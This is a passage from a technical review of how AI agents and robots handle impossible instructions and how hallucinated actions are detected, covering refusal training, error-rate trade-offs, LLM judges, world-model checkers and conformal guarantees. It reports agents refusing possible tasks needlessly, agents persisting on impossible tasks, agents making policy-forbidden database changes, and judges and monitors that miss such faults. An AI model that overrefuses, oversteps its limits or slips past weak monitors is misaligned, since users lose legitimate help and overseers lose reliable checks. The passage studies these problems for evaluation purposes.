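The arm's path in the first 20 actions also closely resembled its path in the valid run. This is weaker evidence, because a motionless arm could also score fairly well if the arm in the valid run had not yet moved far from the shared starting point. The approach measure is limited in a different way, because a robot that moved closer to inspect an object before declining would look persistent, even though inspection may be the right action.

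Telling the models to check the instruction first did not reliably help. π0-FAST and OpenVLA completed the original task less often when the instruction was impossible, but their success on valid tasks fell more. The two rates fell by 20.8 and 38.8 percentage points for π0-FAST, and by 5.4 and 20.2 points for OpenVLA.

### Teaching agents to refuse

Training can produce more selective refusals, though researchers often don't report the rate at which trained models refuse possible tasks. Hsieh and colleagues trained a robot model on a mixture of valid and false instructions and tested it on nine simulated tasks. It correctly handled every false instruction that named a plausible object and 95.6 per cent of the absurd ones. Its success rate on valid tasks was 42.7 per cent, compared with 38.7 per cent for the model they started from, a difference well within the margin of error.

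Hsieh and colleagues do not report how many valid instructions the model refused. Its success rate on valid instructions is so low that needless refusals could be common or absent. The overall score averages results on valid and false instructions, so it can hide failure on the valid ones. On the jar-closing task, the model completed none of the valid instructions but still scored 50 per cent overall.

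Song and colleagues' results allow a tighter estimate of needless refusals. Their model produces either an "act" signal or a "reject" signal, which stops the arm, and they trained it on more than 14,000 faulty instructions. When ordinary instructions used familiar wording, the model completed the first task in 95.7 per cent of sequences, so it refused at most 4.3 per cent of those tasks. With unfamiliar wording, it completed 80.9 per cent, so it could have refused up to 19.1 per cent.

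Simply asking an agent that operates screens to check the instruction can make it much more likely to stop when the task cannot be done. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 handled 76.2 per cent of possible instructions correctly but stopped for only 4.4 per cent of self-contradictory ones and 1.1 per cent of those that conflicted with the screen. When asked to check, it stopped for 50.6 per cent of the self-contradictory instructions and 48.4 per cent of those that conflicted with the screen, and it still handled 76.2 per cent of the possible ones correctly.

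Huang and colleagues then added a method that alters a model's internal activity to push it towards stopping. A separate test of that activity determines when to apply the push. Across five open models, the prompt and the push together raised correct stops from 6.9 to 58.6 per cent, while success on possible tasks fell only from 75.8 to 73.2 per cent. The test was essential because applying the push to every input cut one model's success on possible tasks from 70.8 to 46.2 per cent and another's from 76.8 to 29.2 per cent.

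These gains were smaller when the agent had to discover the problem for itself. On 50 longer tasks where the conflict emerged only after several steps, correct stops rose from 2 to 36 per cent. Learning to refuse one kind of request may also not carry over to another. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that training a model to reject false questions about valid images did not teach it to decline valid questions about invalid images. Some versions trained specifically to decline also rejected a fifth of valid images.

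Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made software tasks impossible by removing the tools that every successful run had used. Single agents kept working on 23.5 per cent (GPT-5.5) to 73.9 per cent (Qwen3.5-9B) of these tasks. When one model planned and another executed, the best pair kept working on only 2.6 per cent. That figure alone doesn't show whether the pair was better at noticing missing tools or just refused more readily.

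### Counting both kinds of error

The agent should decline all 6,069 of Yeke and colleagues' instructions, so a program that answered "I can't do that" to everything would score 100 per cent. With an ordinary prompt, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined 39.0 per cent. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, telling Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 when to abstain and giving it examples raised the share it declined from 18.2 to 93.6 per cent.

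An invented test shows how to correct this. Three agents each receive 80 possible tasks and 20 impossible ones:

| Agent (illustrative) | Impossible tasks attempted | Possible tasks refused | False attempts (%) | Needless refusals (%) | Average of the two rates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 5 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 25 | 5 | 15 |
| Refuses everything | 0 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
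| Attempts everything | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

A detector that counts only attempts at impossible tasks gives its best score to an agent that refuses every task. If the detector instead averages the rate of attempts at impossible tasks and the rate of refusals of possible ones, the selective agent ranks first. The agent that refuses everything and the agent that attempts everything both score 50 per cent, whatever the mix of tasks.

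The average treats the two rates as equally important, which may not suit a particular system. If a false attempt does harm F and a needless refusal does harm R, the selective agent's errors do 5F + 4R of harm and the refusing agent's do 80R. Refusing everything does less harm only if F is more than 15.2 times R. That might be true of deleting files, but probably not of fetching cups. Neither error rate measures whether the attempts succeed, so a developer also needs the share of feasible tasks that the agent completes.

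The number of errors a refusal system makes depends on the mix of possible and impossible tasks as well as on its error rates. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) tested a refusal system on 510 possible and 54 impossible screen instructions. One version wrongly refused 3.3 per cent of the possible instructions and failed to refuse 31.5 per cent of the impossible ones, which is about 17 errors of each kind. *Pre-VLA* (2026), which checks robot movements before execution, wrongly rejected 4.9 per cent of valid movements and let through 2 per cent of invalid ones. Because most movements in the test were valid, the wrong rejections made up 28 per cent of all rejections.

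### Whether a needless refusal is a hallucination

Like the robot's report that nothing could be done about the dirty shirt, a refusal can make a false claim. Suppose a robot has to fetch a plate from the kitchen and reports, "There is no plate in the kitchen." The verdict depends on whether there is a plate and on how well the robot searched:

| Definition | Plate there, robot barely looked | Plate hidden, robot searched thoroughly | No plate, robot barely looked | No plate, robot searched thoroughly |
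|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot be carried out (single action) | No | No | No | No |
| Cannot be carried out or misses the goal (whole plan) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assumes something false | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Conflicts with the context | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Makes no progress | Yes | Yes | No | No |

As with the shirt, the results of the two feasibility tests don't depend on whether the report is true. The report is a hallucination under the test for whole plans even when there is no plate to bring.

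The definitions based on false assumptions and on context disagree about the two middle cases. In one, the robot searches thoroughly but misses a hidden plate, so it makes a false report that fits everything it saw. In the other, the robot guesses correctly from the doorway without evidence for its report, much like the agent that invented how long an inspection would last.

The last row assumes that the goal is either to bring the plate or to report correctly that it is missing, and that the evaluator knows the facts. If the goal is only to bring the plate, the task cannot be completed, and Hammar and colleagues' test counts every action in such a task as hallucinated, even a correct refusal.

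Chakraborty and colleagues' flexible definition of hallucination normally excludes refusals. But a developer who treats refusals as plausible could count false refusals as hallucinations, and could also require a proper search. Planning researchers would call both false reports errors.

A more cautious report, such as "I have not found a plate", would be true in all four cases. The "not found" output in VLN-NF could be read this way, but Su and colleagues define it to mean that the object is not in the room. By that definition, an agent that stops at the door and outputs "not found" while the object is inside has said something false.

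## What detectors measure when no answer is known

The researchers behind VLN-NF could score every "not found" because they had a list of what was in each room. A robot in an ordinary home has no such list, so developers check its actions with a substitute, such as a set of rules or a second model. Each substitute suits some definitions of a hallucinated action better than others:

| Substitute | Faults it suits best | What it tends to miss | What it tends to flag wrongly |
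|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | Impossible actions, broken rules | Faults that no rule mentions | Exceptions to a crude rule |
| Hand-built simulator | Impossible actions, plans that miss the goal | Facts that its builders left out | Good actions that it cannot represent |
| Learned world model | The same, and lack of progress | Bad actions that it wrongly predicts will work | Good actions in unfamiliar situations |
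| Model as judge | Conflict with instructions or the record | Faults spread over many steps | Correct runs, if it is too strict or lacks facts |
| Agreement among samples | None directly | Mistakes that the model repeats | Several good alternatives |
| Stated confidence | Guesses presented as knowledge | Confident mistakes | Sensible attempts with an uncertain result |

Agreement and confidence are attractive measures because they require only the model's output. But neither directly shows whether an action is possible, allowed or useful, so a developer has to test how well they predict the fault he or she wants to detect.

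### Rules and simulators

A rule checker is the natural detector for impossible actions and broken rules. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it misses anything its rules don't cover.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows how much a single rule can catch in tau2-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and can change records in a database. A written policy determines which changes the agent may make. Im's rule check compares whether the task called for a database change with whether the agent made one. If the agent cancels a booking that the policy forbids it to cancel, the check flags this as a forbidden change.

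Two people labelled 120 of the 2,160 runs. In 53 of those, they judged that the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. The rule check caught 24 of the 53, including all 11 forbidden changes. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The check also flagged as wrong 6 of the 67 runs in which people judged the decision correct.

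This check doesn't require the correct final database, but someone has to record beforehand whether each task calls for a change. That record is a small part of an answer key. Im suggests that a company could record this for each type of request. That may be difficult, because a request to cancel a booking calls for a change only if the booking qualifies, so someone would still have to apply the policy to each case.

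A hand-built simulator can run a whole plan, so it can test whether each step is possible and whether the plan reaches the goal. However, its facts can be wrong or out of date, and it may reject good actions that its builders did not provide for.

### Simulators learned from data

When no simulator exists, developers can train a world model, a network that predicts an agent's next observation from its actions and past observations. A planner can then use the model to test actions before the agent takes them.

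These predictions can themselves be wrong. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) uses "hallucination" for predictions that look fluent and plausible but depart from how the environment really behaves. This is close to the definitions of hallucination in text. Hansen and Wang can apply it because they have the real simulators for their tasks, which provide a correct answer for each prediction.

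They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated tasks and identified three kinds of failure:

- **Perceptual:** the model turns an unfamiliar scene into a familiar one. Given a new maze, it may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
- **Action-marginalised:** the prediction hardly depends on what the agent does.
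- **Scene-diverging:** a prediction over many steps comes to include impossible events, such as the ball in the video game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Each failure would cause a checker to make different errors. If its maze had walls in the wrong places, the checker would approve some blocked routes and reject some open ones. If its predictions ignored the agent's actions, it would rate good and bad actions much the same. Scene divergence would matter most for long plans.

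On ten tasks outside the training data, the model's predicted images were further from the true images than a forecast that repeated the last frame. A planner using a version of the model with equally poor images still scored 0.276 on these tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.118 for random actions. Image quality is therefore an imperfect guide to how useful a world model is for choosing actions.

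Hansen and Wang also propose three warning signs that can be measured without a correct answer:

1. Turn the predicted state into an image and encode that image again. A large difference from the original state suggests that the prediction is unlike anything in the training data.
2. Measure how much the prediction still shifts during the later steps of its calculation.
3. Repeat the prediction with different random noise and measure how much the results vary.

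Busy scenes raise all three measures, so the researchers divide each by the amount of motion in the scene. On 9,000 test sequences from the training tasks, each measure's correlation with the error in the predicted images had an absolute value of about 0.80, which is strong for a detector without labels. However, a mistake about whether a gripper is holding the soap may change only a few pixels and still ruin a plan. A warning also means only that the model's evaluation of an action is unreliable, so the action itself may be good.

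Hansen and Wang attribute the failures mainly to gaps in the training data. When they sampled every task equally often, all three warning signs fell and the predictions improved slightly. They then collected 50 runs of each new task, choosing actions whose results the model seemed likely to predict badly. This raised the planner's score from 0.276 to 0.325, close to the 0.362 it reached with recordings of experts. Recordings of random actions gave 0.228, so the kind of data mattered as well as the amount. These scores come from only three trials per task. The study tested one model size, only in simulation, so it doesn't show whether larger models or real robots have the same problem.

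### Models as judges

When a fault is hard to express as a rule, developers often ask a language model to judge the record of a run. This suits definitions based on context, because the judge model can read the same instructions and observations as the agent. The judge model in MIRAGE-Bench agreed with people in about three quarters of cases, but results elsewhere vary widely.

Some judges agree closely with people. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests whether phone agents follow a user's preferences, the judge agreed with people on 95.7 per cent of individual criteria and 97.0 per cent of whole tasks. In *iOSWorld* (2026), another test of phone agents, the judge and the human annotators disagreed on 148 criteria. The judge was too lenient on 79 of these and too strict on 69, so it had no strong bias either way.

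Judges are less reliable when they have to combine evidence from many steps. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their limits, found that judges agreed strongly with people on checks of file reading, environment integrity and resource overuse. The judges struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, because they had to track its actions through a long log and work out their combined effect. Judges may also overlook a call to a tool that was never defined, or a call that gives a real tool the wrong values (*BabelJudge*, 2026).

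High overall agreement can hide missed faults. If 5 of 100 runs contain a fault and a judge passes all 100, it agrees with people 95 per cent of the time. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) therefore counted how many real faults an automatic check caught. They studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, using program-generated test conversations. In one batch, the check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems that people had confirmed. In a batch of 100 conversations, it caught none of 23 confirmed defects.

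The judge inside this check flagged more problems than those figures suggest. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described a problem with confirming an order or with the contents of the basket. But it could score a conversation only on the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the 114 notes under tone of voice. The final verdict ignored the scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule.

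The catch rate of zero therefore reflects how the developers had connected the system as much as what the judge could recognise. Zhang and colleagues sorted the notes by keyword, so we can't tell how many of them were correct. Still, a judge needs a category for each kind of fault, and the final verdict has to use it. *OSWorld-Pro* comes closer to this by having its judge identify the subgoal of each step, then assess whether that subgoal is feasible and whether the agent made progress. Feasibility and progress belong to different definitions of a hallucinated action, so separate answers are more useful than one overall mark.

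### One set of runs, three ground truths

A detector's score also depends on what its developers count as the truth. The two people who labelled Im's runs answered three questions about each: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it made the right decision about changing the database. Im scored four detectors against each set of answers. One detector compares the final database and the agent's required actions with an answer key. The others are the rule check, a judge running GPT-4.1 mini, and the same judge with the policy document:

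| Agreement with people (%) | Request handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision about changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the answer key | 81.8 | 65.3 | 75.8 |
| Rule check | 76.6 | 59.5 | 70.8 |
| Judge | 58.4 | 67.2 | 57.5 |
| Judge with the policy | 62.2 | 67.1 | 60.0 |
| Always answering "yes" | 56.8 | 68.8 | 55.6 |

The rule check beat the plain judge by 18 points on the first question and by 13 on the third. It came last on the policy question, although the differences there could be due to chance. No detector did better on that question than a program that always answered "yes".

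The labels may be part of the difficulty. The two labellers, Im and someone from the same organisation, agreed about the policy in only 74.2 per cent of runs, even after meeting to align their criteria. Much of that agreement could have arisen by chance. They settled the remaining differences through discussion.

Im does not call any of these faults hallucination, but they fit the definitions in different ways. An agent that cancels a protected booking has taken a feasible action that breaks a hard constraint and conflicts with its instructions. It has also assumed something false if it misread the booking, but not if it ignored the policy. None of the studies described here scores one detector directly against several definitions of a hallucinated action, though Im's comes closest.

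Im also tried stronger judges, this time on the full records of the labelled runs. The table shows how many of the 11 forbidden changes each judge let through, and how many of the 55 runs that people judged correct on all three questions it failed:

| | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
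| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Rule check | 0 | 2 |

Giving the judges the policy made almost no difference to the two weaker ones. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change but also marked 40 of the 55 correct runs as failures, so it became stricter without getting better at telling good runs from bad ones.

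Missing information can also cause false alarms. In some runs, a checking model had to approve each change before the agent made it. To keep the input short, Im's system passed on only the first 800 characters of each message. In one run, an order's status came at character 950, so it was cut. The checker, faithful to the context it had, rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending, and the system then blocked the change.

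### Agreement among predictions

Im's judge gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time when it assessed the same run twice, but its verdict matched the answer key on only 56.2 per cent of runs. A model can be consistently wrong, which limits any detector based on agreement.

Such detectors ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign of possible hallucination. For plans, comparing the actions directly would cause many false alarms, because different actions can work equally well. For example, half of a model's plans might go left around a kitchen island and half might go right, and both routes may be equally good.

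Hammar and colleagues, who define a hallucinated action as one that makes no progress, compare predicted results instead. Their system has a language model propose N actions and predict the time T_i that would remain after each one. It then calculates a consistency score:

λ = exp(−(β/N) · Σ (T_i − T̄)²)

Here T̄ is the average prediction, and β controls how quickly the score falls as the predictions spread out. If the score is above a threshold γ, the system chooses the action with the shortest predicted time. Otherwise it abstains, gets feedback from an expert or from a test on a virtual copy of the network, and asks the model for new proposals.

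With β = 0.5, if three proposals predict 4, 4 and 4 remaining actions, all the predictions equal their average and the score is 1. If they predict 2, 4 and 6, the squared differences from the average are 4, 0 and 4, and the score is exp(−0.5 × 8/3), or about 0.26. Different routes that each leave four actions do not lower the score, so this method does not flag the good alternatives that a comparison of actions would.

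Three identical wrong predictions also give a score of 1, and even correct predictions don't guarantee a correct verdict. In the earlier example of an infected workstation or server, the operator expected four more actions at the start. Suppose the model proposes patches for three different vulnerabilities that don't exist. Each patch would still leave four actions, so correct predictions give a score of 1 and the system accepts a hallucinated action. This happens because the score only compares the proposals with one another, while the definition compares the time remaining before and after an action.

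The score can also reject a good action because the alternatives are bad. In the same example, starting to clean the workstation leaves three actions, patching an imaginary vulnerability leaves four, and shutting down an unrelated machine leaves five. A model that predicts these numbers correctly has identified the best action, but with the settings from Hammar and colleagues' experiments, β = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, the score is 0.55 and the system abstains.

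Those settings are so strict that whole-number predictions pass only if all three are identical, since even 4, 4 and 5 score only 0.82. Hammar and colleagues use predictions of 10, 12 and 11 to illustrate proposals with similar predicted effectiveness, but these score 0.548 and would also fail. This may be one reason why an average of 1.13 out of 2.24 requests for feedback were unnecessary.

The score was still useful in practice. In tests on 25 incidents, removing the abstention step raised the average probability of a hallucinated action from 0.02 to 0.06.

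Agreement is harder to interpret for robot movements. The robot models that kept reaching for an object's old position would have produced almost identical movements on repeated attempts. The opposite problem occurs in some systems that generate several candidate movements by adding random disturbances. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026), which studies when vision-language-action models should abstain, finds that the model's internal signals then measure those disturbances rather than the model's uncertainty.

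### What a 5 per cent guarantee covers

Hammar and colleagues prove a guarantee for their threshold. Each of their 100 hand-labelled examples is a set of proposals from which the system would have chosen a hallucinated action if it never abstained. To accept at most 5 per cent of such cases, the method ranks the 100 consistency scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at number ⌈101 × 0.95⌉ = 96. If a new hallucinated case comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing above the threshold is 5/101, just under 5 per cent.

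The guarantee limits how often the system accepts an action that is hallucinated. It does not limit the share of accepted actions that are hallucinated, which is what an operator reading the recommendations would want to know. That share also depends on how many of the proposals are bad to begin with. Suppose the system accepts 5 per cent of hallucinated actions and 70 per cent of good ones:

| Hallucinated proposals (of 1,000, illustrative) | Hallucinated actions accepted | Good actions accepted | Share of accepted actions that are hallucinated (%) |
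|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 560 | 2 |
| 800 | 40 | 140 | 22 |

The guarantee holds in both rows. A model that faces an unfamiliar kind of attack would probably make more bad proposals, which would raise the share. The new cases might also differ from the 100 used to set the threshold, and then the guarantee would no longer apply.

The guarantee also applies to only one definition of hallucination. Hammar and colleagues set their threshold using actions they had judged to be hallucinated, so the guarantee doesn't cover actions that make progress but break a company's rules. A developer who wanted to catch those actions would have to collect examples and might arrive at a very different threshold.

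Trying again after an abstention creates a further problem, because the feedback changes the model's input and later proposals may not resemble the ones used for calibration. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) reports a related difficulty with image descriptions. It aims to keep the rate of unsupported claims below a chosen level. A filter that could only accept or withhold each claim had to withhold 82 per cent of them to reach a rate of 5 per cent. Letting the system gather more evidence increased the number of accepted claims, but a simple way of doing so broke the guarantee on unsupported claims in almost every test.

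### Confidence and asking for help

Kalai and colleagues, who proved the lower bound on errors for birthdays, also offer a view of hallucination based on confidence. They argue that most tests give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so a model scores better by guessing. They propose that tests state a required confidence level, t. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

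With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. At 95 per cent confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so the model should answer. At 80 per cent, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should abstain. On this view, the fault is presenting a guess as knowledge. A tester can measure it by counting how often a model guesses instead of abstaining on the questions it fails to answer correctly.

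This view has two advantages for actions. A robot is judged by what it had reason to expect, and its confidence can be measured before it acts, when a warning is most useful.

But attempting an action is different from asserting a fact, because the right confidence threshold depends on how much harm failure would do and on what the agent could learn by trying. Trying the tap may be sensible even at 50 per cent confidence, while wiping a server may be reckless at 95 per cent. A single threshold for all actions would therefore flag some sensible attempts, and no threshold will catch a mistake about which the model is completely confident.

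Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, made an early attempt to use confidence in robot planning. Their system, KnowNo, chooses each step as follows:

1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model assigns a confidence to each option.
3. The system keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold.
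4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal. If the model gives the plastic bowl a confidence of 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, and the threshold is 0.3, both are above the threshold and the robot asks which one to use. If the confidences are 0.8 and 0.1, only the plastic bowl is above the threshold, so the robot takes it.

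The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method based on the same kind of ranking argument as Hammar and colleagues' guarantee. Ren and colleagues collect 400 situations with a known correct step, record how much confidence the model gives that step, and set the threshold low enough that the correct step passes at the desired rate. On new tasks from the same distribution, the robot will complete at least that share, provided the person helping it always answers correctly. This guarantee concerns overall success, whereas Hammar and colleagues' concerns accepting bad actions.

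KnowNo needs an answer key to set its threshold, but not once it is in use. Its basic version also assumes that exactly one option is correct. If both bowls were safe and the user had no preference, a robot that kept both options would ask an unnecessary question. Ren and colleagues extend the method to handle several acceptable options. They report that KnowNo needed 10 to 24 per cent less human help than the methods they compared it with.

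The guarantee holds even when the model's confidence is useless, because the robot can always ask for help. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) gives an extreme example, in which a Gemma model with one billion parameters planned in a simple grid world with six possible actions. Before any extra training, the model was highly confident in a wrong action in every test. To meet a 95 per cent target, the system had to keep all six actions at every step, so it always asked for help. It completed every mission only because a person chose every action.

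Wang and colleagues then trained the model on correct plans and penalised it when the system kept more options than necessary. At the same target, the system asked for help at 9.7 per cent of steps and completed 98.7 per cent of missions, 49.8 per cent of them without any help. Training on correct plans without the penalty had lowered the help rate to 12.7 per cent, so most of the improvement came from learning the task. Any report of a success rate that includes human help therefore has to give the help rate too.

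Other successors change what the confidence refers to. *LBAP* (2024) combines the language model's confidence with a separate estimate of whether each action is feasible, much as SayCan did. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a vision-language model that chooses among candidate robot actions. Its scoring rule penalises the model for leaving out any suitable option, which allows for tasks with several right answers.

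### Each extra try adds risk

A system that can reject a plan can also ask for another one. This gives it more chances to find a good plan, but also more chances to accept a bad one. Soh and Lim analyse a planner that proposes up to q plans, has an imperfect verifier check each one and returns the first that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts any given invalid plan with probability at most ε, the probability H of returning an invalid plan satisfies:

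H ≤ q · ε

With a false-acceptance rate of 1 per cent and 20 tries, the limit is 20 per cent. The actual risk is usually lower because the search stops once the verifier accepts a plan. It depends heavily on how many of the proposed plans are valid. Suppose the verifier also accepts 90 per cent of valid plans, and the planner's proposals do not improve from one try to the next:

| Valid plans among the proposals (%, illustrative) | Returns an invalid plan (%) | Returns a valid plan (%) | Returns nothing after 20 tries (%) |
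|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1 | 98.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 11.7 | 55.7 | 32.6 |
| 0 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 81.8 |

A verifier that looks reliable when half of the plans are valid can therefore let through many bad plans on a harder task. On an impossible task, where the right response is to return nothing, it would still return a plan 18.2 per cent of the time.

Valid plans are rare on long tasks because each step adds a chance of error. If only 0.5 per cent of complete plans are valid, a verifier that accepts all of them and only 1 per cent of invalid plans would still accept about two invalid plans for each valid one. More tries would not improve that ratio.

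Soh and Lim prove that when a verifier only accepts or rejects complete plans, the number of tries needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. They recommend using the verifier's feedback to improve the next proposals. For example, a planner could check the beginning of a plan and, if that part is invalid, discard every plan that begins with it. If the share of valid proposals grows by a constant factor each round, the number of rounds needed grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

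Their limit assumes that the false-acceptance rate holds for every plan the planner might propose. This is hard to satisfy when the verifier is a learned world model, because a planner's search tends to find the model's errors, as with unreachable subgoals. A developer who measured a 1 per cent error rate on ordinary plans could see a much higher rate on the plans the search selects.
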